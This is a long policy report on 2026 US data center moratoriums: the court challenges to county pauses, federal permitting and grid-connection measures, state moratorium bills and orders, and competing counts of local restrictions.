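The most popular posts were often about politics or a striking number. One said a Wyoming data center would soon use five times as much power as the state's "human occupants". Wyoming's homes use about 340 MW on average, according to EIA data, so the claim implies a data center of about 1,700 MW. Developers have proposed campuses that large, but the claim would be true only if they soon build one and run it at full power.

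Only 96 posts favored data centers, and the researchers found 12 of them clear enough to group by theme. Five were about investment and economic benefits, four about reusing waste heat and three about renewable energy. One post claimed that data centers in Arizona produce 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon of water as golf courses. Even if that is true, golf courses are an easy comparison because they use a lot of water and pay little tax for it.

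## How moratoriums have fared in court

In 2026 developers defeated county data center moratoriums in Texas, North Carolina and California. One argued that the county had no power to adopt a moratorium, another that its project already had a right to proceed, and the third that there was no emergency. Local governments have won some cases too. In October the Ohio Supreme Court sided with the village of Lordstown, and a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's suit.

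### No power to pause: Hill County, Texas

On May 12, 2026, the commissioners of Hill County, in rural North Texas, voted 3–2 to pause new data centers and some large energy projects outside the county's cities for up to a year. Hill County appears to have been the first Texas county to do so. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Commissioner Jim Holcomb, who voted yes, wanted to "tap the brakes" and study the issue. Developers had called him as late as 10 p.m. the night before to ask him to vote no.

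The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27 for more than $100 million. It had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months on Project Aquila, a 1,235 MW data center, and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million.

RCM Hill mainly argued in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) that Texas counties have only the powers that the state constitution and statutes give them. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2020 that a county can claim an implied power only if that power is indispensable to one the state has expressly granted, and that judges should resolve doubts against the county. RCM Hill argued that no statute lets a county halt construction, and cited a 2023 opinion in which the state attorney general concluded that another county had no power to pause solar farms.

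According to the complaint, County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commissioners, said "it's illegal" of the moratorium at the May 12 meeting and then voted for it. The county attorney told the commissioners that he did not believe they had the authority to impose it.

RCM Hill also faced a July 10 deadline. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was about to study many large loads together and allocate power to them. To take part, the company had to attest by that date that it held every discretionary approval it needed, or needed none. It had been relying on a letter in which Brassell confirmed that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit, but it could not make the attestation while the moratorium was in force. Missing the study could have delayed the project by a year or more.

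On June 4, 23 days after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it, although The Texas Tribune and WilmerHale put the gap at two weeks. The commissioners wanted to protect taxpayers from liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). RCM Hill later withdrew its suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees from a contingency fund, KXXV reported. The company probably accepted a thousandth of its claim because it mainly wanted to keep its place in ERCOT's study.

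No judge ruled on the county's powers, but its legal position looked very weak. The commissioners replaced the pause with a checklist for data center developers, which Brassell thought was easier to defend legally. He may be right, because asking developers for information restricts them much less than halting construction. But the county would still need a state law that lets it enforce the checklist.

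### Vested rights: Chatham County, North Carolina

A North Carolina statute allows moratoriums, so Chatham County clearly had the power to adopt one. On February 11, 2026, its commissioners paused data centers for a year. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* says they wanted time to study the effects on infrastructure, water, energy and pollution before permitting any projects. The dispute is about whether the pause could stop a project that ECO TIP West had been planning for years on land zoned for heavy industry.

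The company wants to build a 750 MW data center, which would include cryptocurrency mining. In September 2025 the utility, Duke Energy, asked the company to get confirmation from the county that the zoning allowed the project. On October 29 the company's lawyer emailed the county attorney that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. County staff issued an "official zoning interpretation" the same day. It allowed data processing by right if the site had public water and sewer service, and the next day the planning director confirmed that the site had both.

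ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 23, argues that this document is a development permit and gave the company a vested right. Nobody appealed the county's interpretation within 30 days, so the company also considers it final. At the February hearing, the company had asked the commissioners to recognize an exemption. It says the county attorney later refused a written request without giving reasons.

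The county reasonably answered that confirming a use is legal is different from approving a building, and that staff had written the letter in a hurry to help the company with its utility. Not all of the $11 million depended on the letter, either. The company began spending in 2022, so it may have spent much of the money by October 2025. For that earlier spending, it relies on the site's industrial zoning and on other permits from the county and state.

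In September a state judge sided with the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. ECO TIP West had given the court several grounds for ruling in its favor: vested rights, an exemption under the moratorium statute, "permit choice" rights to a review under the old rules, and a violation of the state's limits on down-zoning. The ruling exempts only one developer, so the pause probably still applies to others until it expires in February 2027. There was no public sign of an appeal by early December.

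A trial judge's decision does not bind courts elsewhere in the state, but it may encourage other developers to ask for zoning letters early. These letters are cheap and routine, and WilmerHale already advises its clients to obtain key permits and document what they spend in reliance on them. The ruling may also have made other counties more cautious. Around the end of September, Forsyth County's commissioners rejected a moratorium after their attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

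### No emergency: Imperial County, California

Imperial County, California, had allowed data centers by right in its industrial zones since 2017. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, a company run by the lawyer and developer Sebastian Rucci, proposed a 330 MW data center there that would be the largest in the state. County staff confirmed in September 2025 that the zoning permitted it.

On June 16, 2026, after months of protests, the county supervisors unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium that covered pending projects, according to the local news site inewsource (2026). Rucci's company sued six days later. On July 14 the supervisors extended the moratorium to a year. Staff could still process applications but not approve them, inewsource reported.

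The county had used the same urgency procedure as Coachella, so it had to find that approving permits "would result" in a "current and immediate threat" to the public. In Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* (2026), Rucci called the moratorium a "manufactured emergency". He argued that hearing neighbors' complaints did not amount to finding a threat, and that the supposed threat was not sudden, because the county had been processing his plans for more than a year.

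At a hearing on July 28, Judge Jeffrey Jones pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" behind the freeze, according to WilmerHale. Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze* also described him as doubtful of the county's justification.

Jones ruled against the county on August 21. In the June ordinance, the supervisors had cited "concerns regarding adverse effects" near homes and schools and written that permits "may result" in data centers that conflicted with zoning rules still under study. Jones held in Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026) that a possible conflict with future rules is not a threat to anyone's health or safety.

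The supervisors had improved the wording in July, finding that permits "would result" in such a conflict and that staff would soon have to issue them because data centers were allowed by right. Jones accepted both findings but still could not tell what harm the county feared. He wrote that if the supervisors had stated facts showing how the approvals would threaten the public, he would not have reweighed those facts or decided whether they were true.

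He relied on two earlier California cases. In 2019 an appeals court had struck down a pause on charter schools in Huntington Park because inquiries from schools and a need to study new rules were not an immediate threat. In a 1997 case, by contrast, Sutter County had found that development agreements about to take effect could radically change the county before its voters could act.

The ruling is narrower than Rucci's petition. Jones did not decide whether a county can freeze applications it has already accepted as complete, or whether the supervisors had unfairly targeted one project. He also refused to order the county to process the company's applications in a particular way.

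Imperial County (2026) announced on August 31 that staff were drafting a new moratorium to meet the judge's objections. They were still working on it on September 22, according to Dodd (2026), and there seems to have been no vote by early December.

Rucci still can't build the data center because another judge, in a separate case, overturned its approval. The judge found that county officials had illegally shielded the project from state environmental review (Suzuki 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). That review could delay the data center as much as the moratorium would have.

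### Newer suits in Tennessee

DC Blox, a data center developer, has sued Nashville in federal court over a moratorium and new rules that stalled two data centers beside the city's zoo. Techstrong IT reported that the company had paid $23 million for the land. Like ECO TIP West, DC Blox claims a vested right. The city's zoning administrator had already ruled that the zoning allowed data centers, according to Capital Analytics Associates' *Nashville business news today*. DC Blox calls the moratorium "a targeted attack" and says the city kept processing permits for another data center while freezing the company's.

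In October a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, possibly this one. The judge found that the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can correct the complaint and refile.

In a third Tennessee dispute, the Beacon Center, a legal group representing the company ExoticRidge, argues that Hawkins County banned data centers without evidence of harm while leaving more damaging industries alone. It also argues that the ban was really a zoning ordinance, so the county should have followed the state's zoning procedure. The procedural claim may be more promising because a judge can accept it without deciding how harmful data centers are.

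### Takings and other constitutional arguments

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has applied this to some regulations, and it usually requires payment when a rule permanently destroys all of a property's economic value. In Tahoe-Sierra, the 2002 Lake Tahoe case, landowners argued that the 32 months of pauses had taken all the value of their land for that period.

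The court rejected this because a property's value includes its use after a pause ends. It said judges should instead weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The majority also worried that if governments had to pay for every delay, officials would rush decisions or give up on planning. Since then, landowners have usually lost takings claims over temporary pauses. But the court suggested that pauses longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism", though it accepted a much longer one at Lake Tahoe.

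RCM Hill's takings claim shows how hard this test is to meet. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land mostly appraised at $7,100 an acre. It argued that the moratorium removed the only use that justified the price and made its contracts worthless. But the land would have kept its value as farmland and could have been used for a data center a year later. RCM Hill's best answer was the ERCOT deadline, because if the company lost its place in the power study, it might not get it back when the moratorium ended.

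WilmerHale expects developers to try other constitutional arguments, though it warns that these depend heavily on the facts of each case. Developers are already using one of them, equal protection. Rucci complained that Imperial County let asphalt plants and fertilizer factories build right up to residential property lines but froze only data centers. Courts usually allow governments to treat industries differently if there is any rational reason to do so. DC Blox's claim looks stronger because it compares two data centers in the same city.

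The Constitution's commerce clause bars states and localities from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively. A challenge on this ground seems weak against a pause that treats local and out-of-state developers alike. It would be stronger if a council exempted local companies.

A developer could also argue that federal law preempts a moratorium. The Federal Power Act, for example, gives federal regulators authority over wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission. But a zoning pause doesn't set electricity prices, and the developer would have to show that it interferes with something the Act reserves to federal regulators.

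Even a doubtful constitutional claim puts pressure on a small county. ECO TIP West asked for damages and attorney's fees under federal civil rights law. A county facing such a claim has to pay its own lawyers and, if it loses, may have to pay the developer's too.

### Making a pause easier to defend

The first step is to identify the law that authorizes the pause and have the local government's attorney confirm it before scheduling a vote. If there is no such law, as in Hill County, improving the moratorium's wording won't help. The county's commissioners would have saved $100,000 by checking this first.

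The Imperial County decision gives the clearest guidance on findings. A county could write, for example, that its code requires staff to approve a pending project within weeks, that the project would use a stated amount of water, and that local wells cannot supply it without cutting pressure to nearby homes. It should then state that approval would cause that harm, instead of saying that residents are concerned. States without California's emergency test may not require this much, but specific facts still help show that a pause is reasonable. The facts also need to be accurate, because some judges examine the evidence, as the judge in New Jersey's Middletown water case did.

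A moratorium should also exempt projects with vested rights and give developers a way to claim that exemption. Officials can then examine the developer's permits and spending and explain their decision in writing, which ECO TIP West says Chatham County never did. A moratorium can't remove a vested right, and an exemption may keep one developer's lawsuit from threatening the whole measure. Residents may still object, since the exempt project is often the one they wanted to stop.

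Officials should apply the pause equally to similar projects and describe its purpose carefully. A month before Imperial County's vote, one supervisor said he wanted to put the data center "at this specific location to rest", and Rucci quoted him in the lawsuit. Ample public notice also helps. Imperial County published the proposed moratorium on a Friday evening and adopted it the following Tuesday, which made it easier for Rucci to portray the measure as rushed.

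Under Tahoe-Sierra, the safest moratorium lasts a year or less and has a schedule for writing the new rules. Officials should document that work as they go, because they will need the record if they ask for an extension or a developer sues.

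## Federal support for data centers and the response of the states

While developers challenged local moratoriums in court, President Donald Trump's administration tried to speed up data center construction nationwide. By early December 2026, it had eased federal permitting and offered federal land, but no federal law or order had overridden a local moratorium. Several states were considering their own moratoriums.

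### The 2025 executive order and federal land

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the power plants and lines that serve them. It directs agencies to look for types of projects that can skip a full federal environmental review, and the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer suitable land. The Commerce Department is to make funding available for qualifying projects, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watt's Next* (2025).

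The order carries out part of the AI Action Plan, a set of policy goals that the White House released the same month. According to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan treats data centers as a matter of economic and national security. A day after the order, the Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centers, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee.

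These measures do little for a developer in a place like Lowell or Cave City, because a data center on private farmland may need few federal permits and must still comply with local zoning.

### Connecting large loads to the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to regulate how customers with loads above 20 MW connect to transmission lines. States and utilities had mostly handled these connections until then.

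On June 18, 2026, FERC took a more limited step, ordering regional grid operators to fix their own rules for data centers (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded the decision.

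In October FERC rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, cut power to large loads that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC found that this provision intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

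Faster grid connections would remove one of the industry's worst delays, but developers would still need permission to build. Faster connections could also make local moratoriums matter more, because a one-year pause has little effect on a project that would have waited years for power anyway.

### Who pays for the power

In March 2026, technology companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House to protect consumers from the companies' power costs. In July, Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had also signed it, according to *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026).

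Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said his Ratepayer Protection Act would turn the pledge into law (Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*). But the bill would only have required state regulators to consider a federal standard for charging data centers, and they could have rejected it (E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*). Google and Microsoft supported the bill. The House passed it on September 16 (Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026)), but Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it because he thought it didn't go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026)).

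Heinrich then helped sponsor a much broader law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3. It changes how agencies review projects under three major environmental laws, including the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. It also shortens the time for environmental challenges, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction, according to *Trump signs energy permits bill* (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Geman (2026) reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the fight over the law deeply divided Democrats.

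The law is also meant to make new AI data centers cover the electricity costs they add (41NBC's *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026)). The White House, which promoted the law, projects that it could cut a household's electricity bills by up to $366 a year, according to EconoTimes' *Trump signs law to change US energy project permitting* (2026). The savings will depend partly on whether data centers must cover increases in wholesale prices, which accounted for most of the added household cost in the Texas model, or only the cost of new lines and substations.

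Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed a different solution, the DATA Act, which would reduce federal regulation for data centers that supply their own power and have no connection to the grid. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* notes that going off-grid could protect other ratepayers but may not be realistic for every data center. Generating power on site can also cause a lot of local pollution. Amazon is backing a gas plant for an off-grid campus in Pecos County, Texas, with permits for up to 7.65 gigawatts, about the size of the plant planned for Stratos in Utah.

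### What federal law can do about local zoning

Because zoning power comes from the states, a president cannot cancel a town's moratorium by executive order unless Congress has authorized it. Congress could probably limit local data center bans, because data centers are part of interstate commerce.

Congress has overridden local rules for other industries. Bracewell (2026), a law firm that works for energy companies, cites gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for federal preemption. Federal regulators can approve an interstate pipeline over a county's objections. The magazine Reason, which had defended Stratos in May, cites the 1996 Telecommunications Act in *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026). That law leaves towns most decisions about where cell towers go but bars them from prohibiting wireless service. A similar law for data centers would threaten New Jersey's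 bans more than it would threaten a one-year pause like Baltimore's.

Local zoning generally can't block the federal government's own use of federal land, but some state and local rules can still apply to a private company that leases it.

There was no public sign by early December of a federal order or bill to override local data center pauses. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws came closest. In it, he told his advisers to draft a law that would preempt many of those laws but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

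Some of the industry's supporters want President Trump to go further. In *How Trump can fight data center bans*, Overcash (2026) argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums. In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls on Congress to state that a president cannot use emergency powers to override zoning. Any attempt to use those powers this way would certainly be challenged in court, and judges would probably look for clear permission from Congress.

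Two Republicans in the House have introduced bills to protect local control. Tom Barrett, who represents the Lansing area of Michigan, where several townships had adopted moratoriums, introduced his in August. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would forbid federal agencies to "override, bypass, or displace" local zoning for data centers on non-federal land, or to withhold money for data centers to make a town give up its zoning power.

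Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced the other bill in June. It would restrict developers' ability to sue local governments that reject data centers, and would deny federal tax incentives to developers without a binding community benefit agreement, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). Bresnahan's bill could help a small township more than Barrett's, since the cost of a lawsuit led Saline Township to settle.

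### The proposal for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to WilmerHale. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24.

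Unlike most local moratoriums, the bill sets no end date. The pause would last until Congress agreed on how to regulate AI, which could take years.

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has drafted a milder proposal. His office's *Protecting communities from data center impacts discussion draft* would require developers to get a federal certificate before building a data center that uses more than 50 MW.

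Neither moratorium bill had passed by early December. Both bills, along with Barrett's and Bresnahan's, will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped data centers above 20 MW until November 2027 while a council studied their effects on the grid and ratepayers. It passed on April 14, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026).

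Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a data center planned in the town of Jay, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York, reports that development there was already under way.

A one-sentence exemption for the project, like the one in LaGrange, Georgia, would have met Governor Mills's objection. Without it, Maine did not get the pause that both she and the legislature said they wanted. Mills said she would set up a similar council anyway, but its study would not stop construction in the meantime.

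### New York's order

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4. It would have imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more and required utilities to put large data centers in a separate rate class. The original bill had a three-year moratorium. The shortened one would have ended at least six months before the state's environmental report came out, because the report was due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law.

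New York Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill. She said in June that her administration was "under enormous pressure to make some decisions on these projects", according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which created the first statewide moratorium in the country. For a year, state agencies will not issue discretionary environmental permits for data centers that would draw more than 50 MW.

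The higher threshold makes little difference to the five large proposals in the state that the Rockefeller Institute describes, because all of them are far above either limit. The smallest, in Albany, would draw 180 MW, and the largest, near Massena, would draw 635 MW and have 316 diesel generators.

The order is narrower than the bill, which would have stopped the siting and construction of data centers and kept new ones from starting operations. The order pauses only certain environmental permits, so a developer that already has those permits, or doesn't need them, can continue. Local moratoriums may therefore still be useful. The town of Lysander, near Syracuse, adopted a six-month moratorium on May 7 after more than 350 people came to a meeting about a 300 MW project.

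During the pause, the state's Department of Public Service will study the effects of data centers on energy, water and air. The order also calls for a framework to help towns negotiate with developers over local hiring, childcare and infrastructure. WilmerHale suggests that Hochul may have been unsure whether the concerns were well founded or how best to address them.

Trump called the pause a "terrible decision" the next day and demanded that Hochul reverse it. She refused within hours, according to *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (Stan, 2026). Trump had no obvious way to force a reversal, since the order concerns the state's own permits.

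### Texas

Texas took a looser approach, with no fixed end date and no new law. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had told state agencies to halt data center approvals until they had audited the projects' demand for power and water. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a special session of the legislature.

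Miller was right that the directive was weaker than a law, because the governor could end it at any time. But state agencies can withhold their own approvals, so the directive avoided the problem that defeated Hill County's moratorium in June and could have delayed some projects that a county had no power to stop.

### Bills in other states

The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states with moratorium bills in 2026. Besides Maine and New York, they include Maryland and Michigan, where bills stalled in committee. The bills in the other ten states differ widely in the size of data center they cover.

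| State | Proposal | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | No local permits until December 2028 | None | Failed |
| Minnesota | No permits until a state report, July 2027 at the earliest | 100 MW | Pending in June |
| New Hampshire | One-year pause on construction | None | Pending in June |
| Oklahoma | No construction until November 2029 | 100 MW | Pending in June |
| Pennsylvania | Three-year pause | 25 MW | Pending in June |
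| South Carolina | No local approvals until the state adopts rules | 5 MW | Pending in June |
| South Dakota | No construction or expansion until June 30, 2027 | 50 MW | Failed |
| Vermont | Pause on AI data centers until 2030 | 100 MW | Pending in June |
| Virginia | Pause until July 2028, or until the backlog of grid requests clears | 1 MW | Failed |
| Wisconsin | No operation until developers meet certain conditions | 100 MW | Failed |

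Most of these legislatures adjourn by early summer, so the bills still pending in June have probably died, but Pennsylvania's meets all year. Its bill would also let municipalities ban data centers, a large change in a state whose courts expect local zoning to allow every lawful use somewhere. After Governor Josh Shapiro's own data center proposal stalled in the legislature, he restricted development by executive order in August, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*.

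South Dakota rejected a moratorium but passed a "Data Center Bill of Rights". According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the measure makes large data centers cover their own costs and lets local governments regulate or block them. Missouri lawmakers proposed permanent limits, including a ban on hyperscale data centers within five miles of state waters. The ban could cover much of Missouri, depending on how the state defined those waters.

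### State laws that limit local bans

A statewide moratorium also takes the decision on whether to allow data centers away from local governments. Georgia's bill would have stopped a county from approving a data center that its residents wanted. Most preemption laws, however, stop local governments from blocking construction.

West Virginia's 2025 law is the clearest example of a state limiting local control over data centers. It bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise or lighting rules to the large data centers that the state certifies. The state also takes most of the property tax revenue from these data centers.

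Some other states have taken smaller steps. They have cut permitting requirements, set deadlines for local reviews or narrowed the grounds on which a town can refuse a permit, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Florida's SB 484, by contrast, seems to leave most zoning decisions to counties.

Older laws that don't mention data centers probably restrict more towns than these new ones do. New Jersey's limits on moratoriums, Michigan's rule against excluding a land use and North Carolina's law on down-zoning have limited what councils could do. Legislators wrote those laws mainly with housing and ordinary development in mind.

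Reason doubts that many states will follow West Virginia. State legislatures have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, because their members tend to care more about growth than local officials do. But data centers are unpopular statewide, and some governors who once courted them now restrict them. Reason still sees some support for data centers in Washington, but it expects federalism to help the industry more than preemption will.

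### The case for speed

Trump's main argument is competition with China. When he signed the December law, he said China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States only one. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, opposed a moratorium for the same reason, saying in the Washington Examiner article that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China".

This argument is strong against the Sanders bill, which would stop construction everywhere at once, but much weaker against a township's pause, since a developer can usually build elsewhere in the country. The Washington Examiner article puts 54 percent of the world's hyperscale data centers in the United States. A few delayed campuses would not threaten that lead, but hundreds of pauses at once might if they covered enough of the places with available power. The nuclear comparison supports building power plants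 faster but has little bearing on local zoning.

The second argument is that data centers make communities richer. In a social media post on August 31, Trump wrote that communities without them would "end up being backwards and poor", while those that accepted them would get jobs and "far lower taxes". This can persuade people in a town like Jay, Maine, which has lost its mill and may have few other offers. But the tax benefit depends on the tax breaks the state grants. The research group Good Jobs First projects that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state close to $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

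### The case for delay

Supporters of a national moratorium say regulation should come before construction. More than 200 environmental groups have called for one, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, and three Indigenous groups want a three-year pause on tribal lands. Food & Water Watch, which worked on the Sanders bill, rejected the Ratepayer Protection Act as inadequate.

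A national pause would also keep developers from moving a project to another county on the same grid, which local governments can't prevent. However, it would stop projects in places that want them, such as Cheyenne, and well-designed projects along with bad ones.

The case for a pause is strongest when officials are about to learn something or write a rule. New York's order fits that description fairly well because it includes a study and a one-year limit. The Sanders bill has no time limit, so the pause could continue if Congress failed to agree.

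### What the November elections changed

Several candidates who had campaigned against data centers won on November 3. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had urged Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could act, won the governorship. Governors-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine have also called for statewide pauses. Ruddock reported two days after the vote that candidates with similar positions looked likely to win in Kansas and Alaska.

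Maine seems the most likely of these states to adopt a moratorium soon. Its legislature passed one in April, and the governor who vetoed it is leaving office. In Texas and Georgia, a new governor would need lawmakers' support for a lasting pause but could try a temporary order like Hochul's.

Georgia's voters gave Democrats a majority on the state's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The new majority may affect household bills more than a moratorium would, because the commission decides how utilities charge data centers and which power plants the utilities can build.

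Groups linked to Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, spent millions of dollars on races in several states but achieved little. Ruddock, who sympathizes with the data centers' opponents, cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about the cost of living. The local ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views on data centers because they addressed the issue directly.

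## How many places acted, and whether construction stopped

National counts of local data center restrictions in 2026 range from 54 to 632. The trackers counted at different times, and some included proposals, expired pauses or measures against other industries. By October, about 500 local governments had probably adopted a moratorium or ban. It is much less clear how much construction these measures stopped.

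### Why the counts differ

The spring figures of 54, "more than 60" and 69 mostly come from one tracker, run by the hedge fund Interconnected Capital. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported around May that the tracker listed 50 active moratoriums and four permanent bans, for a total of 54. The article's headline gave 69, which probably includes some places that were still considering a ban or whose pause had ended. The full list had 78 entries, compared with eight a year earlier. By early June, the number of places with moratoriums had passed 60. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, also counted "more than 60" early in the year, but its count included ordinances that restrict data centers without pausing them.

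At the end of June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) cited the news site The Information, which had counted more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023. The vast majority dated from 2026, so the longer period explains little of the difference from Interconnected Capital's figure. The hedge fund more likely missed many small places. The National League of Cities probably did too. Its August list had 76 attempts at a moratorium or ban, Route Fifty reported, but Georgia Tech researchers had counted almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone.

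The 632 figure comes from GatherGov, a company that sells data from local government meetings. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) describes all 632 as jurisdictions that "hit pause", but only 295 had adopted or extended a moratorium by early September. Another 120 had formally introduced one, and 232 had ordered a staff study or legal review. These counts total 647, so some places probably appear in more than one group. GatherGov covers cities and counties but apparently few townships, so 295 is probably too low.

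*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) has the most detailed count, 603 restrictions in 445 counties. Miklian, a professor at the University of Oslo, started with a later version of Bommarito's inventory, kept only the measures that name data centers, and dropped 14 that were still pending. Of the 603 restrictions, 534 date from 2026, 58 from 2025 and 11 from earlier years.

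A fairer comparison uses only the measures in force at the time of each count.

| Count | Headline figure | In force | What else the headline figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito, April | 222 | 148 | Pending and ended measures |
| Tom's Hardware, around May | 69 | 54 | Probably proposed or expired bans |
| Adhikari, September | 632 | 295 | Proposals and staff studies |
| Miklian, November | 603 | 548 | Replaced, expired and rescinded measures |

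Both of Bommarito's April figures include some measures against other industries.

The number of measures is also larger than the number of places. A city that adopts a pause and later replaces it with a new one can appear twice in Miklian's data. This may be why ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a lower number in October. A headline by Stan in early August had already put bans above 500, perhaps because it also counted measures. The figure of 445 counties includes every county where a city, township or village acted, even if the county government did nothing.

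By December the true total of adopted measures was probably higher than any of these counts. Miklian accessed the inventory on September 6, but its systematic search for new measures had ended in July. By early December, more than 120 towns had bans in New Jersey alone. Some errors may also have inflated the counts, since 234 of the 603 records still needed to be checked against their sources.

### Acting before a developer arrives

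Miklian matched the restrictions to 2,191 data center projects from four public sources. In 256 of the 445 counties, those sources listed no project. In another 147, a developer had announced a project by the time of the first restriction. The remaining 42 had only later projects or projects with unclear dates.

A county with no recorded project may still have had reason to expect one. In June, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition to data centers. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months in August after developers approached nearby communities. Other developers may have been talking privately to landowners or officials. The 256 counties are therefore evidence that many local governments acted early, but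 not that they acted without cause.

Restrictions were still more common in counties where projects had been announced. About 27 percent of counties with a recorded project had a restriction, compared with 10 percent of counties without a recorded project. Part of that difference may be due to size, because a large county contains more towns that could act.

First restrictions were also more common soon after a project was announced, though most counties had none within six months. Miklian followed 274 counties from the month of their first recorded project. In 33 of them (12 percent), the first restriction came in that month or the next five, compared with nine in the following six months. After he adjusted for the general rise in restrictions, the monthly chance of a first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher in the first six months and 0.38 points higher in the next six.

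Miklian argues that a company's threat to build elsewhere is much weaker when local officials want the data center to go elsewhere. Political scientists often assume that the threat gives companies power over officials, who want the investment. Miklian's argument fits Harford County, Maryland, and the New Jersey towns better than it fits Gardner, Kansas, where council members worried about their reputation with developers.

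### Whether restrictions spread

Adhikari found that in 88 of 1,030 places where a moratorium had come up, someone at a meeting cited another place's moratorium as a model or a reason to act. El Monte, California, looked at neighboring Montebello's 45-day ordinance, and residents of Ottawa, Kansas, mentioned New York's statewide pause.

Miklian tested whether opposition groups spread restrictions from one county to another. After a county adopted a restriction, a neighboring county with the same opposition group was more likely to adopt one within three months. But the estimate rests on five cases, and its margin of error includes no effect. The data on groups are also weak. A check of 100 entries in the tracker he used found that the naming of the group was fully supported in only seven and partially supported in ten.

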